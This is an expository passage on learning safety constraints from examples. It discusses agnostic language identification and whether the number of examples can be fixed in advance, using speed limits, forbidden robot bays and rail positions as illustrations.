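Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, keep the random draws but allow any distribution, even one that matches no candidate. A candidate's error is the probability that a new example falls outside it, and the learner must find a candidate with the lowest error. If one exists, the learner's expected excess error can fall at an almost exponential rate, even for a class without tell-tales. If the candidates only approach the lowest possible error without reaching it, progress can be arbitrarily slow for some classes.

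This goal is nearly useless for a safety constraint. Permitted examples cannot show that a guess permits too much, so the measure does not count anything extra that the guess permits. A learner that always guesses "no limit" therefore has zero error on every road and meets the goal.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also study a stricter goal, in which the guess must not properly contain another lowest-error candidate. Tell-tales matter again for this goal, because a learner can reach it at an almost exponential rate if some lowest-error candidate has a tell-tale whose members all have positive probability. They also construct a class in which every candidate has a tell-tale, but any deterministic learner that succeeds whenever this condition holds fails on some distribution where it does not, with its probability of error repeatedly returning to nearly one half.

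Even the stricter goal does not make the guess safe. Suppose the candidates are multiples of 10, the true limit is 55, and all drivers obey it and sometimes drive at 51. The strictest limit with zero error is 60, and {51} is a tell-tale for it. The learner can find this limit quickly, but it permits speeds from 56 to 60, which the true limit forbids. Violations in the data cause a similar error. If the class contains every whole-number limit and one driver in a thousand drives at 70, no limit below 70 has zero error.

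The guarantee also doesn't cover the class with one forbidden bay when there are random mistakes. If the robot occasionally enters the forbidden bay, every bay has a positive probability of being visited. The error of "only bay n is forbidden" is the probability of a visit to bay n. With infinitely many bays, these probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so no candidate has the lowest error.

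### A number of examples fixed in advance

Gold's model puts no limit on how many examples a learner may need. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an engineer can name a sufficient number of examples before knowing either the true rule or the order in which examples arrive. With labelled examples from an infinite domain, this is impossible for any class with more than two candidates. Each example is either permitted or forbidden, so among any three candidates, at least two must give it the same label. Since the domain is infinite, some pair of candidates must agree on infinitely many examples, and an adversary can begin the presentation with as many of those as it likes.

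Permitted examples alone can do better here than labelled ones. Yang and colleagues note that whether a fixed number of permitted examples is enough depends on how much the candidates overlap. If no two candidates share N examples, any N different permitted examples identify the rule. If two infinite candidates do share N examples, those may come first and leave the learner unable to choose between the two. Suppose a robot has to stay on one straight rail, which could run anywhere across the floor. Two rails cross at most once, so two different permitted positions identify the right one. A labelled presentation might begin with a million forbidden positions that lie on neither of two possible rails, and these wouldn't help the learner choose between them.

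Most safety rules permit far more than they forbid, so their permitted sets overlap heavily. "Only bay 3 is forbidden" and "only bay 8 is forbidden" both permit every bay except those two. Speed limits of n and n + 1 have n + 1 permitted speeds in common, and this overlap grows without bound as n increases. For either class, no fixed number of permitted examples is enough for every order in which they might be presented, so the lack of a deadline is a real difficulty for these rules and not just a feature of Gold's model.

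The engineer can set a deadline by limiting the class to finitely many candidates and fixing the order of the examples. According to a bound cited by Yang and colleagues, the labels of all runs of up to 2q − 2 actions determine any rule that a machine with at most q states can check. The rule against moving twice in a row needs three states, so runs of up to four actions are enough, and with two possible actions there are only 30 such runs. The bound depends on showing short runs first. In another order, the number of examples required can exceed any given figure.

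The engineer can get the labels without staging violations if they know that the record contains every permitted run of up to four actions. Any run missing from the record that is no longer than four actions must then be a violation.
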